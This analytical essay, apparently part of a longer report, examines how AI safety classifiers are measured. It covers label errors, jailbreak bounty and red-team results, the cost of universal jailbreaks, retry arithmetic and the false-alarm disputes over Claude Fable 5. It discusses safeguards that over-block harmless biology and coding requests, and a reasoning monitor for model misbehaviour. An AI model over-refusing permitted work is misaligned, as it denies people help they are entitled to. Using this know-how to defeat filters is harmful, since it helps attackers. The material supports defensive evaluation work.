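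| Model | Unsafe responses, real prompts | Unsafe responses, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 13.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 2.2% | 1.3% |

All three models failed more often on the real prompts, and GPT-5.2 failed almost five times as often. The synthetic prompts also reversed the order of the two newest models, so a developer who had only those prompts would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was worse than its predecessor. But OpenAI chose difficult cases for both sets and wrote the synthetic ones to cover situations that are rare in real use, so some of the gap may come from differences in what the prompts were about.

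*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found no such gap. The researchers had language models rewrite 200 harmful posts from 4chan, an online forum, and found no significant difference in how other models responded to the originals and the rewrites. However, they used only the 184 rewrites that OpenAI's moderation classifier still recognised as harmful. That was reasonable for studying how models respond, but in a test of a filter, this selection would remove the cases that a classifier is likely to miss.

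In *NodeSyn* (2026), three safety classifiers flagged one set of synthetic material about self-harm significantly more often than either human-written material or a more generic synthetic set. Two synthetic sets on the same subject can therefore give different results. The higher flag rate could mean that the material was more harmful, as the researchers argue, or that it was easier to recognise.

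*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) recommends testing a detector on an independent collection of real harmful content before relying on it. The paper warns that detectors trained on synthetic text can learn its quirks, such as unusual length or a lack of variety. Learning those quirks would raise a detector's score on more text from the same source.

Even a few real cases help, provided the developer reports them separately from synthetic ones. If a filter catches all of 20 real cases, the developer can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 14% of cases like them. A test on 20 cases can't confirm a sensitivity of 99%, but it would probably expose a filter that worked only on synthetic text. Combining the 20 cases with 2,000 synthetic ones would hide that failure.

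### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. When sensitivity is near-perfect, even a few wrong labels can affect the estimate more than the filter's own errors do.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 supposedly harmful cases, but 20 of them (2%) are harmless. A perfect filter would flag the 980 harmful cases and release the other 20. It would appear to have missed 20 cases, for a sensitivity of 98%. In general:

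measured sensitivity = (1 − error share) × true sensitivity + error share × share of mislabelled cases flagged

A developer with a target of 99% would conclude that this filter had failed, and might lower its threshold until it flagged ten of the 20. The filter would catch no more misuse than before. But harmless cases that experts mistook for harmful ones are hard negatives, and live traffic will contain others like them. If 0.1% of the running example's harmless exchanges are similar, and the new threshold flags half of those, the service would refuse about 5,000 more harmless exchanges a day, doubling the cascade's false alarms.

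If experts label a subtle harmful request as harmless, it is left out of the harmful cases used to measure a filter's sensitivity. If the filter also misses that request, the miss isn't counted and the sensitivity estimate is too high. This is especially likely if the experts rely on a language model that makes the same mistakes as the filter.

Label errors are worse still when a developer searches released traffic. Suppose a language model labels all of the nearly 10 million exchanges released in a day and wrongly marks just 0.01% of harmless ones as harmful. It would report about 1,000 misses when there were really one or two, and a cascade with 98.5% sensitivity would appear to have 9%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for estimates of prevalence:

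true rate = (measured rate − labeller's false positive rate) ÷ (labeller's sensitivity − labeller's false positive rate)

The correction doesn't help here, because the developer would have to know the labeller's false positive rate to within about 1 in 10 million. Having experts check each of the 1,000 reported misses is more practical, although they wouldn't see any misses that the labeller overlooked.

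Sometimes the filter and the labels are based on different definitions. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports testing whether a monitor could spot misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. In two groups of tests, the monitor seemed to do worse with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5. OpenAI's staff read the disputed cases and found that the monitor often flagged suspicious reasoning, while the labels depended on whether the final answer was affected. OpenAI concluded that this mismatch may have caused much of the apparent decline, and dropped both groups from future reports until it could improve them. It also warned that the monitor's measured sensitivity was based on relatively few positive cases.

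Rechecking labels is sensible, but a developer who does it only after a bad result will tend to remove the errors that hurt the score and keep the ones that helped it. Reviewers who know they are looking at misses may also be tempted to decide that a borderline case was harmless. A fairer method is to mix the misses with a random sample of the cases the filter caught, and have experts relabel them all without knowing which are which.

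## Testing filters against people who adapt

Even when every label is correct, sensitivity on a fixed test set depends on who chose the cases. A real attacker writes requests, sees which ones the filter blocks, and tries again. A filter that catches 99% of a test set can fail against someone who spends an afternoon looking for requests it misses.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports tests of a stack of detectors that look for attacks on AI applications. The stack caught all 20 inputs in one test set and 22 of 30 in another. If the two sets had been equally hard, all eight misses would have fallen in the second set only about 1% of the time, so the difference is probably not luck. The researchers had designed the 20 inputs in the first set to defeat one detector, which caught none of them. A different classifier caught all 20, but an attacker could have targeted that one next, so the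 perfect score does not show that the stack can withstand attackers who adapt.

### How retrying multiplies a small miss rate

If each of n attempts has the same independent chance of getting past the filter, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (1 − miss rate)ⁿ

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
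| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the miss rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That could be a serious obstacle for someone typing requests by hand, but it may add only a few minutes for someone running a script.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked request unchanged. But people also learn from being blocked. Suppose an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after every ten attempts, reaching 1% for the last ten. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 42%, compared with 9.5% if the attacker had learned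 nothing.

A fixed test set can't measure this learning. The developer has to let people attack the filter and see how much effort they need.

### Anthropic's bounty programme

The most detailed public results come from Cunningham and colleagues, who tested four versions of Anthropic's filters. They gave outside participants access to a protected Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants had to find a single method that got detailed answers to all eight. Payments rose with the number of questions answered, with a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign.

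Language models made a grading checklist for each question from the important details in an unprotected model's answers. A high-risk vulnerability is again an attack that gets at least half of the unprotected model's score on more than five of the eight questions.

The last column of the table gives 95% Poisson intervals, which assume that vulnerabilities are rare and turn up independently at a constant rate.

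| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then combined score | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

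The rates fall from the first system to the last, but all four intervals overlap. Intervals can overlap even when systems really differ, so a direct comparison of the first and last is more informative. If those two were equally easy to break, the last would do at least this much better by chance about 15% of the time. The last system may well be the strongest, but these counts are weak evidence for that.

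The intervals are also too narrow because one participant's queries tend to succeed or fail together. The final system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, or nearly two a minute, so participants probably used scripts to send many of them.

The programme also changed partway through. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward, and shifted money towards attacks that answered more questions. It gave participants test questions with their grading checklists, which should have made it easier to submit a successful attack. It also stopped charging queries against a limited credit. People tend to send more queries when they don't have to pay for them, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the filter is no stronger. These changes affect the results in different directions and by unknown amounts.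 The four systems also protected three different Claude models.

The time a successful attack took is perhaps easier to interpret than the rate per query. The person who found the one vulnerability in the final system estimated that it took them 30 hours. That is a real obstacle for a casual user but less than a week of full-time work for a determined one.

No participant found an attack that got either cascade to answer all eight questions, compared with four such attacks on the oldest system and one on the exchange filter. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in the bounty programme had missed these attacks in 569,000 queries. The researchers report no comparable expert result for the final system, so the bounty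 participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak for it may partly reflect their skill and tools.

### When a test finds nothing

A red team may fail to break a filter because the filter is strong or because the red team is weak. *ACEA* (2026) describes a platform for testing automated attackers against defences, and it helps distinguish these cases by including a defence that does almost nothing. If an attacker beats that defence but never beats another, this is evidence that the other defence is stronger. An attacker that can't beat even the weakest defence is too weak for the test to tell us anything about the others.

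Anthropic's programme had a rough control of this kind, since participants broke the oldest system 13 times. A developer that hires a new red team for a single launch lacks this control unless it also asks the team to attack an older or deliberately weakened version.

### Measuring success against an attacker's budget

A developer can report how robustness changes as the attacker gets more attempts, instead of giving one success rate. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra in a test where automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI plots this success rate against n. The more steeply the curve falls, the more retrying helps the attacker, and the more misleading a good result on the first attempt is.

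OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers OpenAI had not used in training. But it tested the model alone, without the production filters, so the results measure how well the model refuses and can't be used to estimate the filters' sensitivity.

The same system card reports attack success within a fixed number of attempts for a different problem, in which a third party tries to hijack an AI agent. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used 1,810 attacks from its public contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. That chance, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

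The 8.5% figure for 15 attempts would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent. But it could also mean that 8.5% of the scenarios failed on the first attempt and the rest never failed. Retrying would help an attacker a great deal in the first case but not in the second. Results for fewer attempts can distinguish the two cases, and OpenAI plots them for one and ten attempts.

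Money is another way to measure the budget. The non-profit FAR.AI announced a public ranking in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Its researchers combined more than 60 publicly documented methods and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models' safeguards. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

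| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,200 |

The same search broke two of the models hundreds of times, which serves as a control for the comparison. The last two costs are less certain than they look. If the search spent $14,200 on each model without success, the failure could be bad luck, and the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak could be as low as about $4,700, still far above the cost for the other two. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", since an attacker with a new method would not be limited to its collection.

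### Testing the whole stack

Results for separate layers don't establish how well the complete system performs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a stack of seven defences that blocks a request if any one of them flags it. One way to estimate the stack's strength is to attack each layer separately and count the attacks that beat all seven. The paper reports this estimate alongside the result of attacking the assembled stack, and warns that even reordering the seven layers produces a different system.

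One layer was much stronger than the others, and with it in place almost nothing got through. Any method that predicted a figure near zero would have looked accurate, so the researchers ran the test again without that layer. A developer could do the same to find out whether a cascade's other layers would hold if someone defeated the strongest one.

Governments have run some of the most informative tests of complete systems. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in their test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

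*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post from the security vendor Penligent, reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. FAR.AI's search found none on the same model. Both results can be right, because the institute's researchers presumably went beyond a fixed collection of public methods, and they tested earlier versions of the safeguards. OpenAI says that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks.

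OpenAI had four private organisations look for jailbreaks in Astra together with its safeguards. The testers could see which stage had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI may have applied a less strict standard to its own findings, but the outside teams' results evidently didn't rule out further jailbreaks.

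SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards on a fixed set of requests. The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. These figures combine the model's refusals with the filters' blocks, and SecureBio and OpenAI may draw the line between harmful and harmless differently. About one in six of the requests SecureBio thought should be refused got through, even though no one was adapting to the safeguards.

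### Finding and fixing weaknesses

Testers keep finding ways past filters, so developers keep updating them. When someone reports a weakness, the developer reproduces it and judges how serious it is, and engineers then retrain the filter and test it again.

Bounty programmes pay outsiders for reports, although not every programme accepts every kind. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles through private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a bounty platform. Contests also produce reports. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading AI companies.

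Developers also search for jailbreaks automatically. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort rather than success, and a more efficient attacking program could find more jailbreaks with less compute.

With so many reports, a developer needs a way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score 0 today because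 every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar system. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the group is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. A shared scale would make companies' reports easier to compare, but they would often still grade their own failures.

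### One repair in detail

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The severity of the weakness is disputed. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws, which would put the jailbreak at or near zero on Anthropic's own scale.

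Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, and it blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. The model returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. The new classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic had also given the original filter what it calls a safety margin by deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. If an attack makes a request look slightly safer than it is, the filter can still block it, because the threshold also blocks fairly safe-looking material. Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks reported up to then had elicited only behaviour within this margin, not seriously harmful behaviour.

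The speed of a repair matters as much as its quality. Suppose people find one new weakness a month in a filter. If the developer fixes each one in a day, the filter has a known weakness about 3% of the time. If each fix takes 19 days, that rises to more than 60%, unless the developer takes the model offline, as Anthropic did. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have announced round-the-clock teams to handle new reports. Even an instant repair can't undo what an attacker did before anyone reported the weakness.

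### The danger of fitting only known attacks

The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier applies to one attack method that Anthropic already knew about. A retrained filter will nearly always do well on the attack that prompted the retraining, so the developer still has to find out whether it also works on other attacks.

Developers keep a regression set, a collection of past failures that they run against every new version of a filter. This catches cases where retraining the filter to stop one attack has weakened it against another. But the set measures only whether the filter still stops old attacks. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, known jailbreaks from earlier testing and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on the benchmark. Only the search for new methods found new jailbreaks.

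Tests that reuse old attacks can also overstate how well a new model will resist misuse, because people will design new attacks to defeat it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI points out that earlier models were bound to do worse on a similar fixed set of prompts in the system card, because those prompts had been designed to defeat them.

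One remedy is to split the reported attacks by family and keep some methods out of training. OpenAI does something similar with its automated attackers, drawing half of the prompts in each fixed test from an attacker that produced none of the training data. Once a developer uses a held-back method to improve the filter, that method belongs in the regression set, and the developer needs a new one for the next test.

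Cunningham and colleagues also warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, and they recommend regular red-teaming by people. A developer who repeats the red-teaming under the same conditions can measure progress by how long a skilled team needs to find the next weakness. If that time grows with each repair, the filter is probably improving in general. If a new team still breaks the filter in six hours, the repairs have fixed individual weaknesses without making the next one much harder to find.

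## What happens after a flag, and who bears the false alarms

A filter will keep flagging harmless exchanges no matter how often its developer repairs it. How much those false alarms harm users depends on what the service does after a flag, and refusing to answer is only one option.

| Response to a flag | Harmless user | Harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer | Gets no help | Gets no help |
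| Pause for another check | Waits | Waits, and gets the answer if the check clears it |
| Answer with a weaker model | Gets a poorer answer | Gets whatever the weaker model will provide |
| Send to human review afterwards | Usually notices nothing | Gets the answer, but may lose the account later |
| Restrict the account | Loses access, perhaps for unrelated work too | Has to open a new account or go elsewhere |

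### Why a milder response allows a lower threshold

A response to a flag is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the trouble it is likely to cause:

odds that the exchange is harmful > cost to a harmless user ÷ harm prevented if the user is harmful

If a short pause inconveniences a harmless user a hundredth as much as a refusal does and prevents just as much harm, the developer can act when the odds of misuse are a hundred times lower. The developer can then lower the classifier's threshold and miss fewer cases of misuse.

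In the invented cascade used earlier to illustrate threshold setting, one pair of thresholds missed 10 of every 1,000 harmful exchanges and flagged 1,500 harmless ones a day, while a more cautious pair missed 4 but flagged 9,000. If every flag led to a refusal, the cautious pair would burden harmless users six times as much. If flagged exchanges instead went to a weaker model, and harmless users minded that only a sixth as much as a refusal, the cautious pair would burden them no more than the first pair does with refusals, and it would miss fewer than half as many harmful exchanges.

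This works only if the weaker model is safe. The cautious pair would send it 996 of every 1,000 harmful exchanges. If the weaker model gave dangerous help in 1% of those, it would add about 10 failures to the 4 misses, which is worse than refusing at the higher threshold.

Even a weaker substitute model that is good enough for a biologist may also be good enough for an attacker. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Mythos 5.2, which the company offers only to vetted organisations, with Opus 5.5, a less capable model. Mythos scored 85.1% on a protein design test, and Opus scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A scientist switched from Mythos to Opus would lose little on this kind of task, but so would an attacker unless Opus had filters of its own.

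After a flag pauses a task, someone or something has to decide whether it resumes. OpenAI's Astra has a monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues, while on the API the task stops. Asking the user makes sense for checking the model's actions, but in a misuse case the user is the suspect, so a second filter or a human reviewer has to decide.

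### Human review is another stage

Reviewing 5,000 flags a day at three minutes each takes 250 hours, which would occupy about 31 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. In the running example, at most 100 of those flags are real, so each reviewer would see at most about three real cases among 160. A reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right at least 98% of the time, so the developer can't judge reviewers by their accuracy. Instead, it has to mix known harmful cases into the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise.

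If reviewers can release flagged exchanges and they recognise 95% of the harmful ones, they let through about five harmful exchanges a day. The developer could have two people read each flagged exchange and release it only if both consider it harmless. If their errors were independent, the misses would fall to one every four days, but this would take 500 hours of reviewers' time a day. Two reviewers with the same training and written policy will often find the same cases difficult, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

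Reviewers can also miss cases by running out of time. A team of 25 can read 4,000 flags a day, so if 5,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day. After a month, a new flag would wait more than a week. Reading the highest-scoring flags first helps, but the pipeline still misses a real case if nobody ever reads its flag and the service has already released the answer.

### Looking at the whole account

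A filter can identify a harmful user without catching every harmful exchange. Suppose it catches 70% of harmful exchanges, and one user sends five. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so it would flag the account at least once about 99.8% of the time.

One person's requests tend to share a subject, a style and perhaps a jailbreak, so the filter's errors on them are often not independent. Suppose the filter catches 95% of requests from half of the harmful users and 45% from the other half. It still catches 70% overall, but its chance of missing all five requests from a random harmful user is 2.5%, about ten times higher than if the errors were independent. In the extreme case, where it catches every request from 70% of the harmful users and none from the rest, the chance is 30%.

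Counting flags also catches innocent people who use the service heavily. The table compares the user with five harmful exchanges to a harmless user who sends 2,000 exchanges a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. It assumes that errors are independent.

| Flags needed before a closer look | Harmful user caught | Heavy harmless user caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 26% |
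| 3 | 83.7% | 8% |

Specialists get false alarms much more often than the average user. If virologists and security engineers send 1% of the traffic but receive 80% of the false alarms, their false positive rate is about 4% when the average across all traffic is 0.05%. A virologist who sends only 100 exchanges a month would then have a 77% chance of getting at least three false flags that month.

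Detection after the fact can't prevent the first harm. If an account is reviewed only after three flags, the harmful user sends about four harmful requests on average before the review, and may get an answer to each. A review at that point could still stop a novice, but not an expert who needed only one answer. Account-level detection is a poor substitute for blocking the most dangerous requests, though it can catch people whose individual requests look harmless.

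### How OpenAI divides the work

How OpenAI responds depends partly on whether it can review a user's past activity. Some customers use its models under zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts and answers. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity content for these customers unless they have joined Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives identity-checked defenders more freedom. Where OpenAI does keep data, it relies more on monitoring and acting against malicious users afterwards.

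This division makes sense because a reviewer can't read an exchange that wasn't stored. But OpenAI describes the blocks as asynchronous, which suggests that the check runs while the model is answering, so some of the answer could appear before the block takes effect.

Accounts that pass certain flag thresholds get a deeper automated analysis and, in some cases where OpenAI has the data, a human review. The company may then warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that serve many people through one API account can label each person's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

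OpenAI calls account enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expects its monitors to flag some important and valuable work. Trusted Access is meant to keep defenders from being disrupted in this way. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI switched suspicious users to a less capable model. It stopped doing this for cybersecurity with GPT-5.4, but by GPT-5.6 it let users choose to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

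OpenAI built part of its account-level response into Astra itself. It trained the model to be stricter with higher-risk users and refuse more of their dual-use requests, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

A stricter boundary for some accounts is easy to justify statistically. In the running example, only 0.1% of the original classifier's flags are correct, but in a group where one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, 9% would be correct. But the group could include security researchers whose ordinary work attracted the earlier flags. They would face more refusals, and if those refusals counted as further evidence against them, they would find it hard to leave the group.

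OpenAI warned that Astra's checks may stop legitimate work in defensive cybersecurity and on long agent tasks. It expected more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced a public dispute over false alarms as soon as it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about biology or cybersecurity, the service told the user and passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that this would frustrate some users and said it aimed to reduce false alarms.

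According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a fallback. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates of Anthropic's cascade. If sessions averaged ten exchanges and each affected session had one flag, 5% of sessions would be 0.5% of exchanges, ten times the cascade's 0.05%.

Some of the false alarms were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the release, although it soon got a normal answer. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* noted the irony of Anthropic promoting the model for drug discovery while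 rerouting questions about biological and chemical research.

A separate safeguard caused even more anger. Anthropic had planned to degrade Fable 5's answers about developing frontier language models without telling the user. After a day of criticism, it switched to a visible fallback. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised for hiding the safeguard. The spokesperson also said users might see more false positives for a while as Anthropic refined its classifiers.

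Visibility matters for every kind of false alarm. A user who knows about a fallback can complain, apply for access or use another tool, and the complaints help the developer find mistakes. A researcher who doesn't know about a downgrade might draw wrong conclusions from a bad answer. The argument for secrecy is that attackers can also use a visible response to learn which requests the filter catches.

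Programmers also complained after Fable 5 returned in July with a new cyber classifier. *False Positives*, an article from the trade outlet it-daily, describes developers whose requests to find unused lines of code led to a fallback. Words such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in the programming language Rust, and "hook" reportedly triggered the classifier. These are individual reports, so they don't establish how often this happened, but Anthropic had said the classifier would flag routine coding more often.

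Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It has since rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked, as *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. After the change, flagged requests went to Opus 5.

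The new classifier probably made things much better for patients, students and doctors, but its effect on sensitivity is unknown. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Because nearly all flags are false alarms, fallbacks could drop by 85% whether the classifier now catches 99% of harmful requests or only 90%.

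Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, alongside a version with safeguards suited to vetted specialists. *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the release as a response to customers' feedback on safeguards, among other things. On a help page covering both Fable models, Anthropic still promises fewer false positives in the future.

### The case for broad blocking and the case against it

Anthropic defends its broad launch filter by comparing it with the alternative, which was to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months until it had a more precise biology classifier. The company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. A developer can correct a false alarm in the next update, but it can't take back dangerous help once someone has it. Most flagged users also still got an answer, from a weaker model.

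These are good reasons for a temporary broad filter, particularly when the developer doesn't yet know where the filter fails. They are much weaker reasons for blocking material that adds no danger. Any biology textbook explains what a protein is, so flagging a question about it protects nobody directly. A wide safety margin may make disguised requests easier to catch, as Anthropic could reply, but Anthropic has to show that the margin catches attacks a narrower filter would miss.

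False alarms also burden the people whose work does most to reduce the risk, such as vaccine researchers and those who defend computer systems. An average score can hide this burden. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the public model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6%, and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point difference comes from the tasks where the safeguards intervened, so a scientist who does only such tasks could find the public model useless.

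Anthropic doesn't dispute this, and says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports Anthropic's protein design results with its Mythos and Opus models, and acknowledges that the company's most capable model blocked life science research. If AI does speed up the search for new medicines, blocking that research for long could also lead to deaths, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

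The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a filter can tell the two kinds of request apart. If it can, the filter's excessive breadth is a temporary flaw, and better training will remove most of the false alarms. More training won't help if the dangerous request and the useful one are identical.

### When the reviewer can't tell

Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is strong evidence that some requests are of the second kind. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic investigated each case with far more time and information than a three-minute review allows, and still doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

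In one case, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. Such research can help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks, but Anthropic was worried by the combination of the subject and plans to do the work at a military research institute. The text of the request alone would not have shown whether it was misuse.

In another case, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application about a family of viruses in roughly an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Opus 5 was also the fallback for Fable 5's flagged biology requests after the August update. Anthropic considers it less capable in biology, but this case shows that a fallback can still help substantially.

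The last two cases involved toxins with possible medical uses. The classifier let most of the work through by design, because Anthropic had built it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. The company banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. That rule is much easier to apply than one that depends on judging intent.

Press coverage reflected the same uncertainty. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, emphasised how hard it is to determine intent when sophisticated actors can hide their motives. An expert quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* didn't know whether the research was meant for weapons, but found a military institution's involvement concerning. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported some scepticism about the findings.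 Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents, so outsiders can't check its reading of the evidence.

Cases that experts can't label are a problem for measurement as well as enforcement, because they count as neither catches nor misses. A developer could report near-perfect sensitivity to clearly harmful requests while the most capable users sent only ambiguous ones.

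Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both permit the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical dual-use work. It also concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It now has verification programmes for life scientists and for security teams. By default, customers of its Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Anthropic plans to offer automated monitoring of data stored in the customer's own systems as an alternative. Until then, some security customers can keep their zero-retention arrangements.

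Vetting gives a reviewer information that the request doesn't contain, and it lets the developer set a higher threshold for people with a good reason to ask. It also shifts some of the false alarms to people who can't prove they have one, such as independent researchers and students. Bans only partly stop those who fail the checks. In the military institute case, the operator of the platform that had supplied access to Claude returned within days of a ban, and the platform used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

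A genuine scientist at a genuine institution may still be working on a harmful project. Anthropic's report cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Those researchers could have passed an identity check and truthfully described their intentions.
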